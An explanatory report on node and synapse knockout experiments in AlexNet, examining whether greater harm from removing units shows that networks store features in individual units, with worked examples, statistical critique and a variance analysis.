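# Node knockout and synapse knockout as a test of whether neural networks store features in individual units

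## Units, connections, and what it means to store a feature in one of them

Node knockout and synapse knockout are two ways of damaging a trained neural network to find out how it works. An artificial neural network consists of computing elements, called units or nodes, joined by weighted connections, which researchers sometimes call synapses by analogy with the brain. Node knockout silences a randomly chosen share of the units in one layer. Synapse knockout deletes a randomly chosen share of the connections leading into that layer but leaves every unit in place. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied both to AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that removing units did more harm than removing an equal share of connections. One explanation they offered is that units represent features of the image, so removing a unit also removes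 its feature.

Knockout experiments show where damage impairs a network, and researchers infer from this where the network stores a feature. Whether that inference is justified depends on what units and connections do, and on what "stored" means.

### What a unit computes

A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more number, the bias. If the total is negative the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. This last step goes by the name of rectifier, or ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), and the whole calculation fits on one line:

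output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. The rectifier makes each unit nonlinear. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so depth would add nothing. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers are good. After that, the weights and biases normally stay fixed.

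Suppose a unit has inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −1. The total is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. Deleting the first weight (setting it to zero) lowers the output to 1. Deleting the second instead raises it to 3, because that weight's contribution was negative. Deleting the third lowers the total to −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. Losing one connection therefore changes the unit's output in a direction that depends on the weight and the input. Setting all three weights and the bias to zero makes the output 0 for every input, so the unit contributes nothing to the next layer. Cheney and colleagues knock out nodes this way, so both node knockout and synapse knockout consist of setting weights to zero.

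A unit's output (its activation) changes from image to image, so it can track whether some property is present. A connection's weight can help determine what a unit responds to, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't respond to anything itself. A feature is "in" a connection, in the sensible reading, if the network's ability to detect the feature depends on that one weight.

### Filters, and the layout of AlexNet

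Most of the early units in an image network are filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position. Take a three-by-three filter with −1s in the left column, 0s in the middle and 1s on the right. On a patch of even brightness, the sum is zero. Where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, the sum is large, so the filter detects one kind of vertical edge. On a five-by-five greyscale image, this filter fits in nine positions and produces a map of nine activations, all from the same nine weights and one bias. Reusing the weights makes sense because the same kind of edge can appear anywhere in the image. Because the weights are shared, deleting one removes it at all nine positions.

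A layer built this way is a convolutional layer. It contains many filters, each producing its own map, and the filters of the next layer take all of those maps as input. Here "unit" will mean one filter and its whole map, so node knockout removes a complete filter, and "connection" will mean one weight of a filter everywhere it is reused. Each unit in a dense layer takes input from every output of the previous layer, using a separate weight for each output without reusing any.

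AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, with about 60 million adjustable numbers in total. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe it as well known for demonstrating the potential of convolutional networks. Its last layer has one unit for each of 1,000 classes of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the highest output. According to Cheney and colleagues, the convolutional layers build complex features out of simpler ones from the layer below, and the dense layers link the presence or absence of those features to class labels. In a related network, VGG-M, Barrett and colleagues show that early units respond best to edges, while middle units respond to textures and final units to object-like images, though some of the middle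 units have no known description that means much to a person.

Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest outputs; random guessing over 1,000 classes would score 0.005. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a layer's units at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. AlexNet's training applied dropout, which is very close to node knockout, to the first two dense layers but not to the convolutional layers.

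### Features and codes

Cheney and colleagues define a feature as "some unique and invariant property of the image". An invariant property stays the same under irrelevant changes, as a wheel is still a wheel in shade or in sun. Edges and object parts are the usual examples, though Cheney and colleagues say a feature need not be so familiar. In this report, a feature must also be something the network represents and uses, since an image has countless properties that play no part in classifying it.

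The simplest way to represent a set of features with a set of units is to give each feature its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They remark that it is so natural that many people assume it is best, since the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. More broadly, a code is localised if one unit or very few carry each feature. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units carries each feature, and each unit takes part in many features. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, applied this approach to concepts.

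A code is redundant if the same information is available from more than one part, so that losing one part does little harm. Localised and distributed codes can each be redundant or non-redundant.

A toy network that tells apart four classes (cats, buses, cups and trees) illustrates the difference. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). The output layer scores each class by adding up the activations of the units in that class's pattern. The network picks the class with the highest score and breaks ties at random.

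| Code | Cat | Bus | Cup | Tree | Effect of silencing the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dedicated units | 1000 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 | A cat now turns nothing on, and the network has to guess among all four classes |
| The same, with two copies of each unit | 11000000 | 00110000 | 00001100 | 00000011 | No errors |
| Patterns over four units | 1100 | 0011 | 1010 | 0101 | Cat ties with tree, and cup ties with bus |

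If every class is equally common, silencing one dedicated unit lowers overall accuracy from 100% to about 81%, because accuracy on cats falls to 25% while the other classes are unaffected. Silencing one unit of the distributed code lowers overall accuracy to 75%, because accuracy on both cats and cups falls to 50%. These overall scores are close even though the two codes are very different. Silencing one unit of the copied code doesn't lower accuracy, even though that code is as localised as the first.

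(Why would a network bother with patterns? One reason is room. Four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, while dedicated units run out at four classes. Real networks can go further and, by what researchers call superposition, represent more features than they have units.)

### Responding, being necessary, and carrying alone

People easily confuse three claims about a unit and a feature, each of which requires different evidence: that the unit responds to the feature, that the network needs the unit for the feature, and that the unit alone carries the feature.

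To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher shows the network many images and records the activations, or has a computer construct the image that drives the unit hardest. Nothing in that procedure touches the question of what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, have a nice picture for this gap. Throw block letters spelling a word into a pond, and a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the philosophical accounts they draw on, a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature and also influences the system's behaviour in a way that matters for the task. (They add a further condition, that the system must be able to get the feature wrong, on which damage experiments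 have little to say.)

Finding out what a network's performance depends on requires an intervention. Node knockout and synapse knockout are both forms of ablation, the simplest kind of intervention, in which researchers switch off chosen parts of the trained network and see what performance it loses.

The claim that a unit alone carries a feature is stronger than either of these. It means that the unit's activity is enough to tell whether the feature is present, and that no other unit in the layer turns on for that feature. In the toy network with four dedicated units, all three claims are true of the first unit and cats, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. Once the copies are added, the claims are no longer all true. The first unit still responds to cats and only to cats, but the network works without it.

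In the distributed code, the network does need the first unit for cats, since without it accuracy on cats falls to 50%. But that unit's activity can't distinguish a cat from a cup, because it is on for both, and the second unit also turns on for cats. With the first unit gone, the other three still show a different pattern for each class (100, 011, 010 and 101), so a retrained output layer could get every image right. The same is true of the four dedicated units, where removing the cat unit makes cats the only class that leaves the other three off. In both cases the network fails because its output weights suit the old patterns. Ablation without retraining, as in Cheney and colleagues' work, therefore measures the information the network uses with its existing weights, which can be much less than the information that survives.

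This concern also applies to real networks, which contain plenty of redundancy of some kind. Barrett and colleagues cite work in which about 5% of a deep network's parameters were enough to predict most of the others without much loss of performance.

### Arguing from damage

Researchers were using damage to infer how brains store memories long before AlexNet. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Karl Lashley (1930) described rats that had learned a maze and then lost part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Lesions of equal size caused equal loss of the habit, wherever in the cortex he made them. Any lesion above 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while a simpler one survived lesions of up to 50%. Lashley used the term equipotentiality for the capacity of any intact part of a functional area to do the work of the parts destroyed. He used mass action for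 the reduction of performance in proportion to the extent of the injury, a definition quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*.

Lashley did not think this held for everything. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one particular visual area. According to Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, the Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the rat experiments in 1931 and doubted that maze learning could support claims about anything as broad as intelligence. Top-5 accuracy is open to a milder form of the same objection, because it also reduces everything a damaged system can and can't do to one score.

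Lashley was unsure what the lesions meant. The even loss, he wrote, might mean that the specialised cells are widely and uniformly scattered, or that there are no specialised cells. In today's terms, either a localised code with scattered units or a distributed code could produce his result. A few lines later, discussing habits that rats had learned after an injury, he was less cautious and concluded that memory "is not a function of individual cells". Cheney and colleagues take a nearly proportional loss in most of AlexNet's convolutional layers as a sign that units do represent features, and the two inferences can't both be sound as general rules.

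Lashley's work on the cortex included a rough parallel to the two knockouts. He reported, from data he called incomplete, that cutting the fibres that supply a cortical area produced far milder symptoms than destroying the area itself, and that cutting the connections between areas seldom had any detectable effect. The parallel is only rough because there is no common measure for the size of a cut through fibres and the size of a hole in the cortex.

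Artificial networks made that kind of comparison much easier. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, switched off units at random and found that performance tended to decline gradually, a pattern called graceful degradation. Millière and Buckner trace this finding to Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) and Smolensky (1988). They also point out that such experiments give limited evidence about storage, because disabling a unit in a distributed code disrupts interactions across the whole network as well as the unit's own function.

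Comparing the two knockouts adds a control that Lashley lacked, because the amount of damage stays the same while its arrangement changes. All the units in a layer of AlexNet have the same number of incoming weights, so removing 30% of the units deletes as many weights as removing 30% of the weights at random. In a layer of 100 units with 50 incoming weights each, both knockouts remove 1,500 weights. Node knockout removes all the incoming weights from 30 units and leaves the other 70 intact, while synapse knockout removes about 15 from every unit. The experiment tests whether the arrangement matters, and in particular whether losing some units entirely impairs the network more than weakening all of them a little. It is harder to tell whether such a result would show that the features were in the units to begin with.

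## The AlexNet experiment: removing filters and removing weights in equal proportion

In April 2017, Cheney and colleagues released a paper mainly about robustness, or how well a trained network keeps working when its own parts change. This can happen when a network keeps learning during use or when its hardware develops a fault, and it happens in brains as neurons die every day. They bring up the idea that units represent features only when trying to explain why one kind of damage was worse than the other. They did not design the experiment to test that idea, and none of the conditions separates it from their other explanations.

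### Damaging one layer at a time

Cheney and colleagues used a publicly available copy of AlexNet already trained on ImageNet. In each run they chose one layer, damaged a random share of it, and measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. They did not retrain the network, so the scores reflect only the immediate effect of the damage. Each point on their curves is the mean of three to five runs, each with a new random draw. In preliminary experiments they had damaged all the layers together, but they switched to one layer at a time because the effect depended so much on the layer.

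The intact network scored 0.791. Deleting every weight leading into a layer blocks all information about the image, so the network falls to the chance level of 0.005. The two knockouts are identical at 0% and 100%, so they can only differ in between.

The first convolutional layer, conv_1, has 96 filters with 363 weights each, so a 30% knockout of either kind deletes roughly 10,500 weights. Node knockout takes them from about 29 whole filters, and synapse knockout takes around 109 from every filter. Synapse knockout also sets a random share of the biases to zero, to match the biases that removed filters lose. (Whether equal shares of weights amount to equal damage is a separate matter, which depends on how the damage spreads.)

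### What deleting weights did

Deleting half of a layer's weights had very different effects depending on the layer:

| Layer | Filters | Weights per filter | Top-5 accuracy with 50% of weights deleted | Loss relative to 0.791 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv_1 | 96 | 363 | 0.269 | 66.0% |
| conv_2 | 256 | 1,200 | 0.607 | 23.2% |
| conv_3 | 384 | 2,304 | at least 0.708 | under 10.5% |
| conv_4 | 384 | 1,728 | at least 0.708 | under 10.5% |
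| conv_5 | 256 | 1,728 | at least 0.708 | under 10.5% |

The losses here are percentages of the intact network's score, as Cheney and colleagues report them throughout. A 66% loss in conv_1 is therefore a drop of about 52 percentage points.

Deleting over 70% of the weights in any layer after conv_2 reduced the network's performance by less than 30%, while deleting the same proportion from conv_1 left it almost at chance. Deleting 30% of conv_1's weights reduced performance more than deleting 70% from conv_3, conv_4 or conv_5.

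The first two dense layers were even more robust: removing up to 80% of their weights reduced performance by less than 4.8%. Cheney and colleagues find this unsurprising because those layers were trained with dropout. But dropout can't directly explain the robustness of conv_3 to conv_5, which were trained without it.

### What removing filters did

Removing filters (node knockout) reduced accuracy more than removing the same proportion of scattered weights (synapse knockout) in every layer and at every proportion from 10% to 90%, with one exception. When Cheney and colleagues removed 90% of conv_2, they found no detectable difference between the two treatments (p = 0.827). So little of the layer remained that both treatments may have reduced accuracy almost to its minimum.

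The damage was greatest in conv_1. Removing 30% of its filters reduced performance by over 70%, which puts accuracy below about 0.24. Removing 50% reduced it by over 95%, which puts accuracy below 0.04, whereas deleting half the weights at random left it at 0.269. Both networks had lost the same number of weights, but the one missing whole filters classified less than a sixth as many images correctly.

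For the higher convolutional layers, Cheney and colleagues describe the shape of the decline. They fitted straight lines to accuracy as a function of the share removed, and report r², the proportion of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for (1 would be a perfect fit):

| Layers | r² for node knockout | r² for synapse knockout |
|---|---|---|
| conv_1 | 0.715 | 0.930 |
| conv_2 to conv_5 | 0.963 | 0.553 |

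In conv_2 to conv_5, removing filters lowers accuracy almost steadily, while removing weights has little effect until a large share is gone, and then accuracy drops steeply. In conv_1, by contrast, removing weights lowers accuracy steadily. Removing filters from that layer does most of its harm at the start and has little further effect once the layer is sparse.

A straight line from 0.791 to 0.005 passes through about 0.40 at the halfway point. If the node curves for conv_3 to conv_5 were close to such a line, removing half the filters in one of those layers reduced the network's performance by around half, while removing half the weights reduced it by about a tenth at most. This is a rough estimate from the shape of the curves, but it gives an idea of how large the gap was outside conv_1.

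The curves bend, as Cheney and colleagues' description makes clear, but the r² of 0.553 may overstate how much. It is a single figure for four layers, and removing weights affected some layers more than others. With half the weights gone, conv_2 was at 0.607 while the others were at 0.708 or above. If Cheney and colleagues fitted one line to all the points together, these differences would lower r² even if each layer declined in a straight line.

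Dropout also affected the results of node knockout. When the first two dense layers lost units, performance stayed above a straight-line decline, and dropout had already removed units from these layers during training. The harm from removing a unit therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on what the unit responds to.

The output layer is the only one where each unit's meaning is known in advance, because the training labels fix it. Once a class loses its output unit, the network can almost never give that class as an answer, so removing half the output units should make about half the classes unavailable. Accuracy should then fall to roughly 0.40, or slightly more, since fewer classes compete for the top five places. Cheney and colleagues found a straight-line decline, as expected. They say that it reveals little about the network and mainly confirms that their code for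 removing nodes worked.

### How Cheney and colleagues explain the gap

Their first suggestion is that node knockout hurts performance because it leaves the network with fewer units to compute with, whatever those units encode. Removing nodes makes a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) smaller, and the size of that layer can limit which functions the network can approximate. Synapse knockout leaves the layer at its full width.

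They then suggest that a filter may hold information that no other filter holds. In the extreme case, the filters would be "orthogonal basis vectors over the space of features". Each would measure something independent of all the others, so the remaining filters could not make up for a missing one, just as you can't work out a place's north–south position from its east–west position.

Cheney and colleagues put this very cautiously. They write that it "may also be the case" that the information in "certain" filters is unique and "not always" replicated elsewhere, and they draw a conclusion about "features" (their quotation marks) only if this is so. Taken literally, this means that some filters carry some information that others lack. That is much weaker than saying that each feature has its own filter, and it could also be true of a distributed code. A few lines later they are a little bolder,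 saying that the nearly linear decline in conv_2 to conv_5 further supports the idea that nodes represent features. How much it supports that idea depends on what the shape of a damage curve can show in general.

The remaining suggestion is that synapse knockout does so little harm because a filter that has lost some of its weights may still give a partial version, or projection, of what it encoded before. That projection may preserve more of the information than the share of surviving weights would suggest. For example, the three-by-three edge filter with −1s on the left and 1s on the right gives 3 on an edge from brightness 0 to brightness 1, and 0 on an even patch. With one of the 1s deleted, it gives 2 on the edge. On an even patch of brightness 1, the sum is now −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. The filter has lost a sixth of its non-zero weights but still distinguishes the edge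 from the even patch. Removing the whole filter would eliminate this unit's ability to distinguish them.

These suggestions are compatible. Node knockout could remove both computing capacity and unique information from a layer, while synapse knockout leaves usable projections of both. Comparing the two knockouts can't show how much each contributes, because all the suggestions predict the same ordering.

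Cheney and colleagues also infer redundancy from the upper layers' tolerance for losing many weights. They conclude that a typical feature depends on several lower-level features, most of which are enough without the others. They support this with a thought experiment in which every unit represents one feature and depends on just one feature from the layer below. Knocking out a share of the lower units should then do as much harm as knocking out the same share of the connections leading up from them, so a difference between the two would count against one-to-one dependence. The reasoning is sensible, but it compares the units of one layer with the connections into the next, whereas the experiment compares the units of a layer with the connections into that same layer. Applying the thought experiment directly would require comparing, for example, node knockout in conv_2 with synapse knockout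 in conv_3.

They think the features are only partly redundant. Accuracy fell with every increase in the share of deleted weights except the first 10% in the second dense layer, and they take this to mean that no two features carry exactly the same information.

They suggest that the filters in conv_1 depend on one another, so that having only some of them is of little use to the layers above. They also point out that conv_1 receives only pixels, and so may lack the redundant inputs available to higher layers. Damage at the bottom has more layers to pass through, but they conclude that this can't be the whole explanation, because the harm would then keep shrinking from layer to layer, whereas conv_3, conv_4 and conv_5 were harmed about equally.

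### What the p-values can and cannot show

Cheney and colleagues report that the gap between the knockouts is significant, with p below 0.05 in every comparison except the one at 90% in conv_2. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the rank order of the accuracies. Each condition had only three to five runs, so the test had very few values to rank.

Suppose there are three runs of each knockout. Pairing every node run with every synapse run gives nine pairs. Let U be the number of pairs in which the node run has the higher accuracy. If the type of knockout made no difference, U would average 4.5, with a standard deviation of

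√(3 × 3 × (3 + 3 + 1) / 12) ≈ 2.29

If all three node runs score below all three synapse runs, U is 0, which is 4.5 / 2.29 ≈ 1.96 standard deviations from its average. Treating U as normally distributed then gives a two-sided p of 0.0495. If the runs are almost perfectly interleaved, U is 4 or 5, about 0.22 standard deviations from the average, and p is 0.827.

Both numbers appear in the paper. The value for the exception in conv_2 is 0.827, and Cheney and colleagues give 0.0495 as the upper limit for a set of comparisons between layers in their random-noise test. The match strongly suggests that at least these comparisons had three runs on each side and used the normal approximation. They don't name their statistical software, but they worked in Python, and the rank-sum function in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, calculates p this way. It applies no continuity correction, an adjustment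 for the fact that U can only take whole values. With that correction, even fully separated runs would give p ≈ 0.08.

With so few runs, the exact p is easy to calculate by counting, so the normal approximation isn't needed. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, all equally likely if the type of knockout makes no difference. In two of them the groups are completely separated, with the node runs either all at the bottom or all at the top. Complete separation therefore gives an exact two-sided p of 2/20, or 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs in each group. For the interleaved case the exact p is 1. Sills (2024), in *On Integer partitions and the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic*, notes that the normal approximation is less likely to be accurate in small samples and recommends computing the exact distribution instead.

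By the exact test, no comparison with three runs on each side is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Complete separation would give an exact p of 0.029 with four runs on each side and 0.008 with five. Some of the comparisons probably did use more than three runs, because Cheney and colleagues report p-values of 0.0167 or less for the steady decline under synapse knockout, which three runs against three can't reach even under the approximation.

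None of this makes the main finding doubtful. If the type of knockout made no difference, all three node runs would come out below all three synapse runs one time in 20. Testing nine proportions in each of five convolutional layers gives 45 comparisons, so chance should produce that result in two or three of them. Cheney and colleagues report a significant difference in the same direction in all but one of the 45. Each test is weak on its own, but the random draws do not explain a pattern this consistent.

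The size of the gap matters more than any of the p-values. The test uses only ranks, so three fully separated runs give a p-value of 0.0495 whether the node runs are worse by a thousandth or by half of the network's accuracy. The difference between an accuracy below 0.04 and one of 0.269 is large. Any explanation has to account for that size, since a tiny but reliable gap would hardly need a theory of how networks store features.

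More runs would also not show how much the result varies between networks. Each run removes a new random set of filters or weights, but always from the same trained network, so the statistics support a conclusion only about this copy of AlexNet.

### Random noise, and evidence from other networks

Cheney and colleagues tested a second network by adding random noise to every weight leading into a layer, rather than using knockouts. They drew the noise from a normal distribution centred on zero and scaled it to each layer, because typical weights differ so much in size between layers. The weights' standard deviation is 0.0559 in conv_1 and 0.0023 in the first dense layer. A magnitude of 1 means noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights.

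AlexNet was surprisingly robust to this noise. Noise of magnitude 1 in any layer after conv_2 reduced performance by less than 6%, and the lower convolutional layers were again generally more fragile. The pattern was much the same when Cheney and colleagues scored only the network's top answer.

Cheney and colleagues then applied the noise to VGG-16, which has 16 layers to AlexNet's eight. Every layer after the fifth convolutional one lost about 5% or less at magnitude 1, and up to about 24% at magnitude 2. Most earlier layers were more sensitive, but the second convolutional layer lost only 3.6% and 15.3%. These results suggest that the difference between lower and higher layers is not unique to AlexNet. They do not show whether removing units is worse than removing connections, because the noise removes neither and affects every unit in the layer. Cheney and colleagues made that comparison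 only on AlexNet.

Other researchers later compared the two kinds of damage in another network and got the opposite result. *In Silico Modelling of Neurodegeneration Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a workshop abstract, describes an attempt to imitate dementia by gradually damaging a network trained to recognise objects. The researchers deleted weights at random to represent the loss of synapses, and removed whole nodes or filters to represent the loss of neurons. Recognition declined in both cases, but more when the network lost weights.

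The most obvious difference between the earlier comparison and the AlexNet experiment is that the earlier one scattered its deleted weights evenly over the whole network. Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023) report in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration* that it used VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, and they follow its method of deletion. In their own experiment, which sorted small images into ten classes, deleting 20% of the weights this way cut accuracy from 93.7% to 10.0%, the level of chance. Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, had found something similar with 100 classes and 25 separately trained copies of VGG-19. Performance was measurably worse with only 0.2% of the connections gone, and it reached chance by 30%. They did not remove any units, so their work can't settle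 the comparison, but it shows how fragile a network can be when every layer loses weights.

AlexNet, by contrast, kept nearly 90% of its performance or more with half the weights of conv_3, conv_4 or conv_5 missing. When only one layer is damaged, the layers above it are intact and can use whatever gets through. When every layer is damaged, each one works on input that the layers below have already distorted, and the errors can build up. This probably explains why synapse knockout did much less harm in one set of experiments than in the other. It doesn't explain why removing weights should be worse than removing whole filters, since removing filters throughout a network also damages every layer. The networks, images and training differed as well, so the dementia research is not a failed replication of the AlexNet result, but it does mean that "removing units is worse" can't be taken as a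 general rule about convolutional networks.

Moore and colleagues also retrained the network after the damage, which Cheney and colleagues had left for future work. With the deleted 20% of weights held at zero, three more passes through the training images brought accuracy back up from 10.0% to 92.4%. Because retraining changed the surviving weights, this result can't show how much information the damaged network still contained beforehand. But it does show that a network can fall to chance while keeping nearly everything it needs to relearn the task quickly.

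## Why removing units does more harm than removing the same share of connections

Both knockouts set randomly chosen weights to zero, so in a simple enough network you can calculate how much disturbance each one causes. The calculation predicts that removing units does more harm than removing the same share of connections, as Cheney and colleagues found in AlexNet. But it predicts this whether the network spreads a feature over a hundred units or keeps it in one, so we can't tell from this result alone which a network does.

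### How each kind of damage spreads

Take a single unit under synapse knockout. Before it applies the bias and the rectifier, the unit adds up one contribution, wᵢxᵢ, from each of its inputs. Suppose the knockout keeps each weight with probability q, independently of the others. A contribution of size c then equals c with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its average is qc. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or qc² − q²c² = q(1 − q)c². Means always add, and variances add when the deletions are independent. The damaged sum therefore has

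mean = q(w·x)

variance = q(1 − q) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

where w·x is the undamaged sum. So the damage has two parts. The signal shrinks to a fraction q of its former size, and the luck of the draw adds random noise around that smaller value. Multiplying the result by 1/q undoes the shrinkage but not the noise.

Node knockout either leaves a unit's output y intact or sets it to zero. The weights of each layer can be written as a table with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Knocking out a unit deletes its row in its own layer's table. It also in effect deletes the unit's column in the next layer's table. The weights in that column now multiply zero, so every unit in the next layer loses the same input at once.

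Under node knockout, the damaged sum for a next-layer unit with weights v has mean q(v·y) and variance q(1 − q) Σ vⱼ²yⱼ², by the same argument as before. But the errors of different next-layer units are now correlated. If a second unit has weights u, the covariance of the two errors is q(1 − q) Σ vⱼuⱼyⱼ², which is large when both rely on the same units in the damaged layer. Synapse knockout instead gives each unit in the damaged layer its own independent errors, and most of these average out when a next-layer unit sums many such units.

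### A distributed code and a localised code, damaged both ways

Suppose a layer has 100 units. Each unit receives 100 inputs of value 1, with weights of 0.01, so it outputs 1. A downstream unit takes all 100 outputs, also with weights of 0.01, and receives a total input of 1. This code is about as distributed as a code can be. The 100 units are interchangeable, and each supplies a hundredth of the downstream unit's input. Other downstream units can use the same 100 units for other features, for instance by giving half of them negative weights, without affecting the first.

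Now remove each part independently with probability one half, and double the surviving signals to make up for the shrinkage.

- Under synapse knockout, each unit's output has a variance of 4 × ¼ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. The reader averages 100 such outputs with independent errors, which divides the standard deviation by ten. The noise at the reader is 0.01.
- Under node knockout, each unit outputs either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging again divides this by ten, so the noise at the reader is 0.1.

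Node knockout is ten times as noisy, although no unit in this layer holds anything that the other 99 lack.

A localised code gives the same ratio. If one unit carries the feature alone, the reader gives that unit a weight of 1 and ignores the other 99. Synapse knockout leaves noise of 0.1 in the unit, which passes to the reader in full. Node knockout makes the unit output 0 or 2, so the noise is 1.

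The ratio of harm between the two knockouts changes only when the units take fewer inputs. If each unit depends on a single input of its own with a weight of 1, deleting that connection is the same as deleting the unit, so the two knockouts do equal harm.

| Code | Inputs per unit | Noise from synapse knockout | Noise from node knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 100 units | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
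| Spread over 100 units | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Held in one unit | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Held in one unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, the variance a unit passes on under node knockout, divided by the variance under synapse knockout, is

(Σ wᵢxᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

This ratio is n if all n contributions are equal, and close to 1 if one contribution is much larger than the rest. The gap between the knockouts therefore depends on how many inputs each unit pools. The number of units that share a feature does not affect the ratio.

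These figures quantify one of Cheney and colleagues' suggestions, that a filter with some weights missing still gives a usable projection of what it encoded before. They also show that this is enough to make removing units more harmful than removing the same share of connections, even without the other suggestion, that some filters hold unique information. The codes differ in how much noise they let through, since each figure for the single unit is ten times the figure for the spread-out code with the same number of inputs. But an experimenter measures accuracy rather than noise, and the amount of noise needed to change an answer depends on how far apart the network's class scores were before the removal.

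### Where AlexNet differs from the example

All the weights in the example are positive, but real networks also have negative weights. In conv_3, the weights average −0.00004 with a standard deviation of 0.018, so positive and negative weights nearly balance. When contributions cancel, their sum shrinks but the sum of their squares does not, which narrows the gap between node knockout and synapse knockout. If half of a unit's inputs have a weight of 0.11 and the other half −0.09, the sum is still 1, but the squares add up to 1.01, so synapse knockout is about as noisy as node knockout. With a little more cancellation, synapse knockout becomes the noisier of the two. A unit that responds strongly to an image presumably has many contributions of the same sign, which would keep its ratio well above 1, but the weights alone aren't enough to determine how far above.

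The rectifier can also add to the damage from synapse knockout. The damaged sum of the unit just described averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. About one draw in six falls below zero, and the rectifier sets those draws to zero, which raises the average output to about 1.08. Averaging over many units can't remove the extra 0.08, because the bias is upward in all of them. With the same amount of noise, a unit that should be silent, with a sum of −1, will sometimes turn on. Node knockout can't cause such false activity within the damaged layer, since it only turns units off there. But the rectifier also prevents some of the damage from synapse knockout, because a unit whose sum is far below zero stays silent whichever of its weights are removed.

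The example also removes each part independently, so the number removed varies from draw to draw, whereas Cheney and colleagues describe removing a given number of nodes. All the noise in the example comes from this variation. If you remove exactly 50 of the 100 interchangeable units and double the rest, the reader gets exactly 1 every time. The same happens if you remove exactly 5,000 of the layer's 10,000 weights.

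That objection holds only because the units are identical. If half of them instead have weights of 0.02, so that they output 2, and the other half have weights of zero, removing an exact half gives noise of about 0.1 for units and 0.01 for weights, as before. With a fixed number removed, the damage depends on how unequal the parts are, and the units of a rectified layer are usually very unequal on any one image. When units are unequal, some draws also remove important ones and others don't, and the variance at a single reader summarises this difference only crudely.

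In this example, node knockout does more harm than synapse knockout even though the network has no dedicated units. Greater harm from removing units therefore does not prove that units hold features of their own. The example does not predict AlexNet's accuracies.

### Did the two treatments remove the same amount?

Cheney and colleagues matched the two knockouts by the number of incoming weights deleted from a layer. Removing half of conv_3's 384 filters deletes 192 × 2,304 = 442,368 incoming weights, the same number as deleting half the layer's weights at random. But removing filters also disables the conv_4 weights that receive their output. Each conv_3 map goes to half of conv_4's filters, through nine weights in each, or 1,728 weights per map. Losing 192 maps therefore disables another 331,776 weights. In total, node knockout removes or disables 774,144 weights, 1.75 times as many as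 synapse knockout.

*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, distinguishes two ways to cut a layer's weight tensor. Filter pruning removes a filter's own weights, and channel pruning cuts along the other dimension, removing the weights applied to one incoming map. Node knockout is filter pruning in the node's own layer and, as a consequence, channel pruning in the layer above.

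The mismatch varies a great deal with the layer:

| Damaged layer | Its own weights | Weights in the next layer | Weights put out of action by node knockout, per weight deleted by synapse knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv_1 | 34,848 | 307,200 | 9.8 |
| conv_2 | 307,200 | 884,736 | 3.9 |
| conv_3 | 884,736 | 663,552 | 1.75 |
| conv_4 | 663,552 | 442,368 | 1.67 |
| conv_5 | 442,368 | 37,748,736 | 86 |

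Node knockout did more harm in the earlier layers than in the later ones, even though the factor is 9.8 for conv_1 and 86 for conv_5, so the factor doesn't explain why conv_1 is fragile. Counting outgoing weights is also partly double counting, because once a filter outputs zero, losing its outgoing weights does no further harm. The factor of 1.75 shows that whether two knockouts remove "the same number of weights" depends on where you count, but it doesn't measure how much worse node knockout should be.

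Comparing node knockout in one layer with synapse knockout in the next gives a closer match. Removing half of conv_3's filters or deleting half of conv_4's weights removes exactly 331,776 weights from conv_4. Cheney and colleagues also needed this comparison for their thought experiment about one-to-one dependence.

In the closer match, the two knockouts differ in which inputs the readers lose. Suppose the 100 units with outputs of 1 now feed 100 readers instead of one, each with weights of 0.01 on all the units, and a final unit averages the readers. Silencing half the units puts the same noise of 0.1 in every reader, so the final unit also has noise of 0.1. Deleting half the connections between units and readers also puts noise of 0.1 in every reader, but each reader loses a different half. The errors are then independent, and averaging 100 of them reduces the noise in the final unit to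 0.01. The gap is tenfold again, this time purely because node knockout gives all the readers the same error.

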